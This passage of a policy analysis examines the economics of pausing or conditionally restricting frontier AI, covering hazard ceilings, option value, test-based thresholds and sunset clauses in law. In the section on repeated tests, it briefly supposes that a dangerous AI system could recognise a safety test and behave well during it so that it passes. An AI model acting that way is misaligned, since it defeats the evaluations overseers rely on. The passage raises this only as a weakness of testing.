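A government that orders a pause may want to promise that the risk will stay low and that a rival won't take the lead. Gan expresses the first promise as a ceiling on hazard of 0.0492 a month for three frontier companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month for each. The second promise becomes a deadline that lets each level of capability arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed. Whether a government can keep both depends on the unknown productivity of safety research, so Gan starts from a central value and asks how far below it the true productivity could be.

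Without any safety research, the last and most capable model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. At the central productivity, a laboratory that used all its computing power for safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or just over 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. If safety research were only 0.57 times as productive, the work would take all 30 months and leave no computing power for building the model. At any lower productivity, no rule could both meet the deadline and keep the hazard within the ceiling.

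Gan's plan for keeping both is learn-then-replay, described earlier. The laboratory does only safety research at first, here for a year, and then repeats its original development path. Its total computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. At full speed, building stronger models would have taken half of the total. After a year's wait, the same work takes a quarter of that share, or one eighth of the total, which leaves seven eighths for safety research during the replay.

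The plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the central value. At 0.69, the year of learning cuts the hazard of every later model to about a seventh, and the research done during the replay cuts what remains of the last model's hazard to about a sixteenth. Together they reduce the last model's hazard by a factor of 114, which is just enough once step hazard is included. The remaining probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of five years of services. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has not found a plan that works or proved that none exists.

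The ceiling would not guarantee much safety without the plan. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The probability is much lower under the plan because the hazard is usually far below the ceiling and reaches it only at the end.

More than half of the protection comes from research done after the halt is over, so what a pause achieves depends partly on what the laboratory does when it ends. At the central productivity, a twelve-month halt can have very different results:

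| During the year | After the year | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research gets the computing power that was building stronger models | Laboratory returns to its old division of computing power and partly catches up | 20% |
| The same | Laboratory repeats its original path at the original pace | 15% |
| Safety research gets all computing power | Laboratory repeats its original path, with the usual 5% for safety | 9% |
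| Safety research gets all computing power | Laboratory repeats its original path, with all spare power for safety | 2% |

A law that sets only the length of a halt does not determine which of these outcomes follows. Once the halt expired, competition would push companies towards the outcome in the first row, since nothing would stop them from using their larger supply of chips to catch up.

### If safety research is weak

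The numbers in this scenario come from the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months, the 75 percent and the one year China would need to catch up if American companies stopped. The project offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was very uncertain about them. Gan derives the central value for the productivity of safety research from the project's guess about a different policy, that a system of government risk limits could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that a twelve-month pause with no growth in computing power would do the same, and calculates how productive safety research must be for that to happen.

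A lower starting risk would not change the conclusions about productivity. When Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed probabilities of 25, 10 and 5 percent, the minimum values are still 0.57 and 0.69, because the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. A 36-month period lowers them to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers then lose 43 percent of five years of services because they get nothing for the first four years.

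Low productivity matters much more. At a quarter of the central value, a laboratory that did only safety research would need about 69 months to get the last model under the ceiling, missing the deadline by more than three years. The plan also relies on Gan's assumption that safety research goes 2.7 times as fast when its share of computing power rises from 5 percent to 100 percent. If the limit is the number of good researchers and extra chips don't help, the six halvings would take 47 months even at the central productivity.

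Lessons from early models might also not apply to later ones, which is Amodei's worry about the models of 2023. If half of the knowledge carries over, learn-then-replay needs 1.07 times the central productivity, so it fails even when safety research goes as well as Gan expects. Pausing later doesn't easily solve this. No start date meets the ceiling if half of the knowledge fades, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and the laboratory goes back to devoting its usual 5 percent to safety after a twelve-month halt. With a ceiling three times as high, a regulator would have to start the halt between months 13.5 and 15.8, a window of about ten weeks. If the halt begins earlier, too little of the knowledge lasts, and if it begins later, the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling.

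Much of the disagreement about how long to pause seems to be about how productive safety research is. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are not a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. A single year is very valuable at Gan's central value for productivity, but if productivity is a quarter of that, Lifland is right that many years are needed. Measuring how much safety research reduces risk would therefore help more in deciding how long to pause than a better estimate of the risk itself.

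### Stopping or slowing down

A slowdown spreads the same advances over more months. The step hazard stays the same and the state hazard grows, so slowing down does harm if nobody learns anything in the extra time. A pause also adds state hazard, but only from the model in use when it begins. This is a reason to pause early, while that model is still fairly safe.

Gan compares rules that each delay development by up to a year, in a scenario where the probability of catastrophe at full speed is always 75 percent. "Central", "a quarter" and "none" refer to the productivity of safety research.

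| Rule | Central | A quarter | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop, with all computing power serving customers | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| Full stop, with research computing power moved to safety | 20% | 54% | 70% |
| Slowdown, with minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 60% | 80% |
| Slowdown, with only older models allowed to help build new ones | 68% | 87% | 92% |

At the central productivity, the slowdown with minimum shares does slightly better than the best full stop. The slowdown gives safety research a quarter of all computing power for the whole 30 months and leaves about 8 percent for building stronger models. The most important factor in the table is whether safety research gets more computing power. If safety research is weak, a full stop is better, because the slowdown leaves laboratories operating dangerous models for longer.

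The last column shows that a full stop can lower the risk a little even if researchers learn nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the stop, so the laboratory later spends less time at each dangerous level. This works only if the stop comes early. A twelve-month stop that starts in month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by about 8 points if researchers learn nothing. The result also assumes that moving through the levels twice as fast doesn't make each step more dangerous, which people who worry about overhang dispute.

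These results also affect the threshold, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify a stop. In Gan's model, each rule in the table cuts the total hazard by a fixed proportion, so it removes a larger share of a small risk than of a large one. At the central productivity, the stop that gives everything to customers removes 16 percent of a 75 percent risk but about 29 percent of a risk of a few percent. The stop that moves computing power to safety removes 73 percent of the larger risk and 84 percent of the smaller one. The shares for small risks are the relevant ones for a threshold of a few percent, so if the two stops cost the same, the first would need a probability of catastrophe almost three times as high to be worthwhile. The first stop costs somewhat less because customers get more computing power, but it would have to cost about a third as much as the second to have the same threshold.

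The AI Futures Project objects to slowdowns that fix the shares of computing power, because most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. It would prefer rules that limit risk directly and so slow development most near the end. Gan's ceiling works this way, and its effect depends heavily on how productive safety research is. At the central value, the ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe by only about 10 percentage points. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the ceiling lowers the probability by 65 points, slightly more than fixed shares do. If safety research is a quarter as productive, the ceiling raises the probability by 24 points, because laboratories spend many more months operating dangerous models. The case for slowing down late therefore depends on better models improving safety research.

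Amodei and Lifland also disagree about whether to stop at all. Lifland quotes Amodei as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and people would lose its benefits. Lifland wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible, followed by the slowest development that keeps the United States ahead if no international agreement is possible. Unlike a pause, a slowdown doesn't require anyone to pick the right day to stop or restart, and it keeps giving researchers slightly stronger models to study.

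The main practical advantage of a full stop is that it is simple to enforce. The AI Futures Project suggests it as a stopgap until other rules are ready, and one way to enforce it is to make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. But a stop enforced this way is the weaker full stop in the table, which leaves a 63 percent probability of catastrophe. The stronger one requires an inspector to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this very difficult because most research will be a mixture of both. It suggests making companies publish their safety results, so that they gain little by disguising other work as safety research. However, companies might then keep their newest methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful.

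## Restrictions that last until specified evidence arrives

Unlike a pause of fixed length, a conditional restriction lets a government act on what researchers find, lifting it early if the technology looks safe and keeping it if the technology looks dangerous. Economists have studied the value of this flexibility since the 1970s, mostly for land and pollution.

### The value of keeping a choice open

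*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and an article by the economist Claude Henry from the same year analyzed when to go ahead with an irreversible project. Suppose a government can flood a wild valley for a reservoir now or in ten years, but can never restore the valley. Flooding it now earns 6 over the first ten years. After that, a reservoir will be worth either 30 more than a wild valley or 20 less, with equal chances, and people will know which by then.

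A government that waits will build the reservoir only if the news is good. Half the time it gains 30, and the other half it keeps the valley and loses nothing, so waiting is worth 15. A simple cost-benefit analysis misses this because it replaces the uncertain later value with its average, 5, which makes waiting appear to be worth only 5 and flooding the valley now worth 11. The difference of 10 between the two values of waiting is the option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Flooding the valley now makes sense only if the first ten years earn more than 10.

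*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the general formula as the expected value of the best choice made after learning, minus the value of the choice that looks best on average beforehand. This difference can't be negative, because someone who learns more can still make the choice they would have made without learning.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applies a similar idea to companies. A firm can build a factory at a cost it can't recover, and the price of its product may rise or fall next year. The firm holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price, and building the factory uses it up. So a factory with a positive expected profit may still not be worth building yet. Fisher shows that this calculation is the same as the environmental one. In both, waiting has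 option value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and is still free to act on it.

Irreversible actions can still be justified. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a project, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". For example, if the reservoir earned 12 in its first ten years, the government should flood the valley immediately.

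### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

Building advanced AI may be irreversible, and the reasoning about the valley suggests waiting before building it. But a restriction also causes losses that nobody can recover, and the reasoning about the factory suggests waiting before imposing one. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998, a working paper published as a journal article in 2000) covers both kinds of irreversibility. If a rule makes power stations install scrubbers, the money spent on them can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time and some damage to ecosystems is permanent, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both considerations, so it can favor acting too early or too late.

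In one of Pindyck's examples, a rule would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. With his figures for interest and for how fast the pollutant breaks down, a government using a standard analysis would adopt the rule once each ton in the environment did $16 of damage a year. If future damage is uncertain, the government should wait until the damage reaches $32 with typical swings of 20 percent a year, or about $60 with swings of 40 percent.

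In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always means more delay, because adopting the rule commits society to all its future costs while a short wait adds only a little pollution. He concedes that treating every cost of a policy as unrecoverable may be extreme. Saphores and Carr find that when uncertainty about the environment is large enough, polluters should cut emissions immediately. Pindyck also reports that the economist Charles Kolstad, using a model of climate policy that includes learning, found temporary emissions cuts better than permanent ones.

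Frontier AI differs from Pindyck's case in both the risk of waiting and the losses from restricting. A short wait before restricting it might add little risk or, near the end of a period of fast development, most of the risk. The losses depend partly on whether the restriction can be lifted. Lifting it can't recover the lost time or the people who died in the meantime, but the government still gets most of B. Much of the equipment also keeps its value, because companies can move chips from training models to serving customers. By contrast, the OECD gives fishing fleets as an example of investments that can't be converted to another use. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for a restriction that really can end than for a ban. If the restriction has a large chance of persisting, that advantage mostly disappears, and Pindyck's reason for waiting applies to almost all of B.

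### Restrict, test, then decide

The threshold for a conditional restriction depends on how good the evidence is. Suppose a government stops development, has experts test whether the technology is safe, and then either allows it or bans it permanently. A system is dangerous if it would cause a catastrophe, so the probability that it is dangerous is p. Let W be the loss from waiting for the results, d the chance that the tests catch a dangerous system, and s the chance that they clear a safe one.

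If the system is safe, the government gets B with probability s. If it is dangerous, the tests miss it with probability 1 − d and the catastrophe happens. The policy is therefore worth

(1 − p)sB − p(1 − d)L − W.

Subtracting the value of building now, (1 − p)B − pL, leaves

pdL − (1 − p)(1 − s)B − W.

The first term is the catastrophes that the tests prevent, and the second is the benefits lost when they reject a safe system. The policy does more good than harm when

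p* = [W + (1 − s)B]/[dL + (1 − s)B]

is smaller than p. With d = 1, s = 0 and W = 0, the formula gives B/(B + L), the threshold for a permanent ban. A ban is the same as a test that every system fails.

In the usual example, B = 100 and L = 1,000. If W = 6 and the tests catch half of dangerous systems and clear 90 percent of safe ones, the threshold is 16/510, or 3.1 percent, about a third of the ban's 9.1 percent. If the tests catch only a tenth of dangerous systems, the threshold rises to 16/110, or 14.5 percent, which is higher than the ban's.

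The second result is so bad because those tests reject 10 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones, so they provide no information about which systems are dangerous. Whenever the two rejection rates are equal, the threshold is the ban's threshold plus W/[d(B + L)], so the restriction is always harder to justify than a ban. All of the gain from a conditional restriction comes from evidence that can change the decision.

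These are the thresholds for other tests, with the probability of catastrophe above which a ban becomes the better choice:

| Dangerous systems caught | Safe systems cleared | Threshold for restricting and testing | A ban is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.6% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% | 1.4% | 16% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.8% | 44% |
| 50% | 90% | 3.1% | 14% |
| 95% | 50% | 5.6% | 44% |
| 99% | 10% | 8.9% | 20% |
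| 10% | 90% | 14.5% | never the best choice |

When the probability of catastrophe is low, clearing safe systems matters as much as catching dangerous ones. Starting from the test in the middle row, cutting false alarms from 10 to 1 percent lowers the threshold more than raising the share of dangerous systems caught to 90 percent. At higher probabilities, catching dangerous systems matters more.

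The formula treats a failed test as final. In practice, developers would fix the system and try again, so a false alarm would delay them but they would not lose all of B.

### Tests that repeat as the technology gets safer

Bostrom models the case where developers can try again. When AGI first exists, the probability that launching it would cause a catastrophe is unknown, and is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety research lowers this probability, quickly at first and then more slowly, as in his version without tests. Researchers run a test each time research has cut the risk by another 20 percent. A system with a risk of r fails the test with probability r, and the decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to update the odds on the seven possibilities. About every 18 days, the decision-maker chooses whether to launch the system or wait.

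The average risk starts at 50 percent, and research reduces it to 40 percent by the first test. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64 percent. By the third test, research alone would have brought the average to 26 percent. The estimate is then 8.5 percent for a system that has passed all three tests and 47 percent for one that has failed all three. At the rates of progress used earlier to illustrate his declining phases, reaching the third test would take about nine months.

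The result is a rule that sets the launch time by test results instead of a fixed date, so systems launch earlier if they keep passing and later if they keep failing. Compared with the best pause of fixed length, testing sometimes shortens the expected wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. In most of Bostrom's scenarios the expected wait is short, and if the system wasn't very dangerous initially, the decision-maker usually launches it within a year or two. He finds only small gains in percentage terms, which he attributes to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. They can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but not a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. He adds that the tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

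The most doubtful assumption seems to be that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail the tests. A system that could recognise a test and behave well during it might pass because it was dangerous. The tests would then catch few of the worst systems, and even a long run of passes would be weak evidence of safety. Running the tests is also harmless in the model, which is optimistic about unlaunched systems in the same way as his account of the phases.

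### Evidence that comes only from use

Both calculations assume that experts can get the evidence while the restriction is in force. The main objection to conditional restrictions is that some evidence comes only from using the technology, so a ban would stop people from gathering the evidence needed to lift it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a new technology that speeds up growth in every sector that adopts it but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to give it up. Society learns about the danger as time passes without a disaster. Suppose people think there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming and that, if so, it arrives at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without one, they should lower the 20 percent to about 8 percent. The best policy in the model is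 to adopt the technology slowly, sector by sector, and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. If regulators can't set a separate tax for each sector, they can still help by prohibiting the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough, which is a conditional restriction.

Their most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology should often spread more slowly. If the damage grows with the technology's power, faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay loses a smaller share of the total value.

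In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about harms at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Economist Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) shows how much their conclusions depend on this assumption. Gans calls it "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where the chance of discovering a harm rises with the number of people using the technology.

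Gans's model has two periods. Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Without any learning, society should use AI if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. If first-period use would reveal the harm and society could then stop, it should use AI everywhere at any probability up to 39 percent. (The draft prints a slightly different formula for this limit, but the expected values it gives imply 39 percent.) Between 25 and 39 percent, a ban would be a mistake even though using AI in the first period has an expected loss, because what society learns is worth more than that loss.

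The answer changes if society can't stop using AI once it has adopted it. With the same numbers, it should adopt AI everywhere only if the probability of harm is below about 15 percent. At 25 percent it should adopt AI in half the economy, and above about 29 percent not at all. A slightly pessimistic planner should still allow some early use, but much less than if adoption were reversible.

Gans is mostly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and the objection is strong for these harms. Laboratory tests can't show how millions of students will behave when they all have a chatbot, or how a new social media algorithm will affect politics. Learning by doing is much less useful for the catastrophes that justify restrictions on frontier AI, because the decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself, and nobody could respond to it.

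Still, people can learn from warning signs before then. Nobody could have seen the swarm attack that helped change Amodei's mind if no such agents had ever run. During a pause, people can keep learning this way from existing models, but not from the stronger models the pause covers.

In 1985, Fisher and Hanemann addressed a version of this objection raised by other economists, that a developer may have to start a project to find out what it is worth. They agreed that this strengthens the case for some development, such as drilling exploratory wells to see whether there is oil off California. But they thought such cases were uncommon, because most of the uncertainty about developing wild land concerns environmental damage, which scientists can study without building anything. They also asked how much development the information requires, since there is no need to open a whole oil field if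 a few wells are enough.

Frontier AI seems to be somewhere in between. Researchers probably have to build a stronger model to learn much about it, but they may not have to release it. A restriction on release can therefore allow good tests, while a restriction on building may leave researchers guessing about a system that nobody has seen. In the formula, this lowers d, the share of dangerous systems caught. If stopping development altogether cut d from 50 to 10 percent, the threshold would rise from 3.1 to 14.5 percent. A restriction that allows building still carries the danger from the unreleased system, which the formula leaves out.

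### A limit that moves with the evidence

A government can also let the technology grow in steps. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. The company decides how far to scale up and can't scale back down. It cares too little about harm, or gains too much from success, and may know things that the regulator doesn't. The regulator could use taxes, fixed caps or many other rules.

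Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that one of the best rules is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology that the regulator sets at each date using the evidence so far. Suppose the cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. Then society does at least as well as if the regulator had been in control, however the company learns and however selfish it is within the limits of the model. Roughly, this is because a company that cares less about harm than society does will go slower than the cap only when it has learned something bad, and society would want it to slow down then too.

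Of the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator will want to keep later. The proof assumes that the technology has a finite number of possible levels. A regulator might announce a harsh tax to frighten a company and then have good reason to drop it, and a company that expected this would ignore the threat. This matters for conditional restrictions because companies will work harder to meet a condition if they believe the government will do what it promised.

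Koh and Sanguanmoo add that their results still hold if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer. However, they assume that the regulator can see how far the company has gone and can work out the best path from what it knows. The guarantee protects against a company with bad motives but not against a regulator that misreads the evidence.

### Provisional measures in trade and EU law

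Trade law already has a standard form for this kind of restriction. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, normally requires countries to base their rules on a scientific risk assessment. When the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets a country adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has. The country must also seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable period.

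Japan lost a WTO case over these duties in 1999. To keep out the codling moth, it had required exporters to prove that fumigation worked on each variety of fruit, and it defended the rule as a provisional measure. The Appellate Body found that Japan had not looked for the information it needed or reviewed the rule within a reasonable time, although the agreement was only about four years old. In a later case over Japanese rules on apples, the Appellate Body held that the exception for provisional measures applies when there is too little evidence for an adequate risk assessment, and that scientific uncertainty alone is not enough.

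In its February 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, the European Commission asks that precautionary measures be proportionate and consistent, that officials weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and that they review the measures as new scientific data come in. How long a "provisional" measure lasts depends on the state of scientific knowledge, not on a fixed date. It may stay in place as long as the data remain incomplete or inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society.

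These measures differ from ordinary conditional bans because they include a duty to look for evidence. If a government restricts AI until it is safe, but funds no tests and lets nobody else run them, then s = 0. The restriction is then a permanent ban, and justifying it takes the same probability of catastrophe as any permanent ban. The WTO rule can also be enforced, because the exporting country can complain. A national restriction on AI would need another means of enforcement, such as a court that companies could ask to review it.

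Under the Commission's approach, however, a provisional measure can last for decades without breaking any rule if the evidence stays inconclusive. The WTO requires governments to review such measures within a "reasonable period", but they can keep a measure after reviewing it.

### How strong the evidence should be, and who should supply it

The formula can be used to check Carlsmith's warning that demanding near-proof of safety can keep a restriction in place for too long. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent, and the government can repeat the test that catches half of dangerous systems and clears 90 percent of safe ones as often as it likes. Each test costs 6, and the results are independent. The probability falls to 5.8 percent after the system passes once, 3.3 percent after it passes twice and 1.9 percent after it passes three times. Another test is worthwhile only while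 the probability is above about 3 percent, so the government should lift the restriction after the third pass.

Requiring a probability below 0.1 percent would mean requiring nine passes in a row. A safe system has a 73 percent chance of passing three tests in a row but only a 39 percent chance of passing nine, and the extra waiting would lose another 36 out of a B of 100. The tests would also have to be independent, since nine tests that miss the same flaws give little more evidence than one, and independence becomes less plausible as researchers repeat the tests.

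The right level of strictness also depends on how dangerous people think AI is. Suppose a stricter test would catch another 10 percent of dangerous systems. When p is 5 percent, the stricter test is better if it rejects less than about another 5 percent of the safe ones. When p is 20 percent, that limit rises to 25 percent. People who disagree about p will disagree about what evidence is enough, even if they agree on what each test shows. This is a reason to write the standard down before the results arrive.

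Carlsmith thinks rules for stopping need to come with a plan for approving the next step. He would apply standards again at each new level of capability instead of relying on one pause to solve the problem for good. He would also let the standards change if the restriction works badly and unapproved projects are catching up. He suspects governments are less likely to adopt restrictions that lack an approval plan. He allows that a simple halt could still be worth having if the danger is extreme and anything more subtle is too complicated to run.

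Carlsmith would have companies make the case that their systems are safe, in at least as much detail as the nuclear and aviation industries do now, and would make it illegal for them to continue until a neutral third party certifies that they have met clear standards. The Commission's communication describes the same arrangement for products such as medicines, pesticides and food additives, which the law treats as dangerous until the business shows otherwise. The Commission doesn't want this to be a general rule, and would decide case by case whether to put the burden of proof on the producer.

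Companies have the best access to their own models and want the restriction lifted, so they have good reason to pay for the tests. They also have good reason to choose tests likely to give favorable results. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a forerunner of *Technology Speed Limits*, points out that scientists and private laboratories are often best placed to learn about a technology but disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little incentive to report their beliefs honestly. It proposes a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experiments, neither of which requires the regulator to trust the company's reports.

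A condition can also fail because the people who must meet it have no reason to, as with California's nuclear ban, where the missing evidence had to come from the federal government. For AI, the evidence that governments need most may be the productivity of safety research, and a single company gains little by measuring it for everyone. Regulators must write their rules before they know that productivity. In Gan's scenario, customers would lose about two-thirds less if regulators knew that the central estimate was right and didn't have to allow for weak safety research. A government that funded this measurement before imposing a restriction could therefore greatly reduce customers' losses and justify the restriction at a lower probability of catastrophe.

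## Sunset clauses and what happens when the date comes

A restriction with a sunset clause doesn't stay in force just because the evidence is inconclusive. But legislators can renew it when the date comes, so q, the chance that it persists, depends on how they usually decide.

### Who has to act

A permanent law continues until legislators repeal it, and a temporary law ends unless they renew it. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen explains in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that this is the only difference between a permanent law and a temporary law with the same wording.

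The difference is large because passing any law is hard. In the United States a bill normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. In a debate over an import tax in the first Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date the president or a single house could block a repeal. With an expiry date, any one of the three can block a renewal instead. Suppose each independently has an even chance of wanting a rule to continue. A permanent rule then survives 87.5 percent of the time, because repeal needs all three, while a temporary rule survives 12.5 percent of the time, because renewal needs all three. The real gap is smaller, since the three often share a view and congressional leaders can put a renewal into a larger bill that few members want to block.

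A review clause requires somebody to examine the law by a certain date, but the law continues whatever they find, whereas under a sunset clause it expires unless renewed. The British government preferred a review clause for its Justice and Security Bill, which allowed courts to hear sensitive intelligence in secret. In Parallel Parliament's record of the 2013 debate, a minister warned of "significant anxiety" near the end of any fixed period, when the government wanted to reassure its external partners. The government accepted an independent review after five years instead.

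A required review might not be completed. In September 2023 Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security began a review of the questioning powers of ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. The review lapsed without a report in March 2025, when the House of Representatives was dissolved for an election. The powers also had a sunset date in September 2025, so Parliament still had to vote on them, but it only extended them for 18 months while the committee started again.

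### Arguments for and against an expiry date

The US Constitution limits funding for the army to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this rule because it would make Congress debate and vote on keeping an army at least every two years, and would give the opposition a regular chance to warn the public. Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is a general version of Hamilton's. When legislators vote on a renewal, they know at least as much as they did the first time, so they are more likely to choose well if they use what they know. The second vote is most useful when the first decision was probably wrong, because if it was probably right, an expiry date mainly gives opponents another chance to defeat a good law.

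Gersen thinks legislators should usually choose temporary laws for newly recognised risks. People often overestimate a danger after a vivid disaster, and politicians find it hard to do nothing while the public is frightened. A temporary law lets them act immediately and leave the long-term decision until people are calmer. Expiry dates may also make lobbyists more honest, because legislators can punish a company at the next renewal if it misled them at the last one.

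Legislators may learn little from a temporary law about what a permanent one would do. Companies rush to use a temporary tax break, which makes it look more effective than it is. They also put off expensive changes if they expect a rule to lapse, which makes the rule look less effective. Gersen therefore expects temporary laws to be most informative when the evidence comes from something other than the law's own effects, such as scientific research that continues in the meantime. A pause on frontier AI could be informative in this way if safety research continued. But it would be a poor test of how the industry would adapt to a long halt, because companies that expected to restart would have good reason to keep buying chips.

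Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen concedes that legislators can ignore what they have learned. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it hardly affected hiring. But it also let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992 and made a tax credit for low-income housing permanent. Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic expiry is the norm.

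Another objection is that expiry dates make bad laws easier to pass. Doubtful legislators will accept for three years a measure they would reject as a permanent law, and if it then becomes permanent anyway, the clause has done harm. Berman (2013) argues in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* that this happened with American security laws after the attacks of September 2001. In terms of thresholds, legislators vote for the restriction because they assume q is small, although the evidence for a small q is weak.

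Repeated renewals also mean repeated lobbying. James Madison raised this objection when Thomas Jefferson suggested that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years, about one generation. Gersen is less worried because a temporary law is worth less to a lobby than a permanent one, so each lobby will spend less to get it. However, smaller groups may then be able to afford to compete.

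Madison also feared instability, and people who have to plan investments still often raise this objection. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás examines it in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015) and suggests that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society and so provide enough certainty in the long run. In another article, Ranchordás argues that regulators who can't predict an innovation's effects should consider temporary rules that they test and review systematically. Regulators could also use a sunrise clause, which sets out safety rules now but delays when they take effect, so that developers have time to adjust. For AI, this would let development continue during the delay, but it would work only if regulators knew in advance which safety measures to require.

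### State agencies that expire

The largest experiment with expiry dates was the sunset laws that American states applied to government agencies. By Gersen's count, about half of the states passed some kind of sunset law after 1976, mostly to get rid of unnecessary agencies and regulations. States soon lost enthusiasm because reviews took a lot of work and their benefits seemed uncertain. Gersen cites Guido Calabresi's judgment that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway.

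Texas has kept its sunset system since 1977. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), state law gives each agency a date on which it ends unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. Before that date, the commission's staff study the agency and publish recommendations, and its members, most of them legislators, hold a public hearing and vote on what to propose. If no bill passes, the agency can take up to a year to close.

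According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, Texas has carried out 603 reviews, abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and abolished another 54 while transferring or merging their work. That is about one outright abolition for every 14 reviews, or about one of either kind for every six. In 2025 the legislature ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its sunset bill, but moved the lottery to the state's licensing department.

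The reviews have changed what agencies do more than whether they exist. About 80 percent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law, and in two recent sessions the process eliminated 68 kinds of licence and permit, including those for guard dog trainers. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research group, complains that interest groups use sunset bills to make government larger, because legislators think they have to pass them. Any renewal that legislators feel they must pass has this problem, since people who want other measures passed will try to attach them to it.

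Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 statistical study of state sunset laws. The study found that laws putting expiry dates on agencies had the most consistent benefits, though these varied by state. Expiry dates for individual rules helped only when legislators properly examined the rules and the rules lapsed unless somebody acted; otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines".

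### Counter-terrorism powers

The closest study of expiry dates on controversial powers comes from Australia. In 2003 its parliament let the intelligence agency ASIO compel people to answer questions, even if they weren't suspects, and detain them for up to seven days. Blackbourn and McGarrity report in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) that the government won opposition support only by adding a three-year sunset clause, which the opposition leader called a "test run".

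Reviewers then produced evidence, and Parliament mostly ignored it. In 2005 the parliamentary committee found the powers useful but "extraordinary" and recommended renewing them for five years, but the government chose ten. In 2012 the official monitor of security laws concluded that the questioning power was effective but that no real or hypothetical case required detention, which ASIO had never requested. Parliament extended both powers again in 2014, two years before they were due to expire and before the next review. It did not remove the detention power until 2020.

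The government tried to remove the expiry date in 2025, and according to Parliament of Australia's *Tackling terrorism* (2026), the committee now supported making the powers permanent. But Sydney Criminal Lawyers, a law firm critical of the powers, reports that the government dropped this plan in June 2026 after public opposition. In August Parliament renewed the powers for three more years and widened the grounds for questioning adults from three kinds of threat to seven. In a speech, the MP Alex Hawke listed earlier extensions in 2006, 2014, 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2025, so this was the seventh. The clause has given opponents regular chances to win changes, such as the end of detention, but it has never ended the questioning powers in 23 years.

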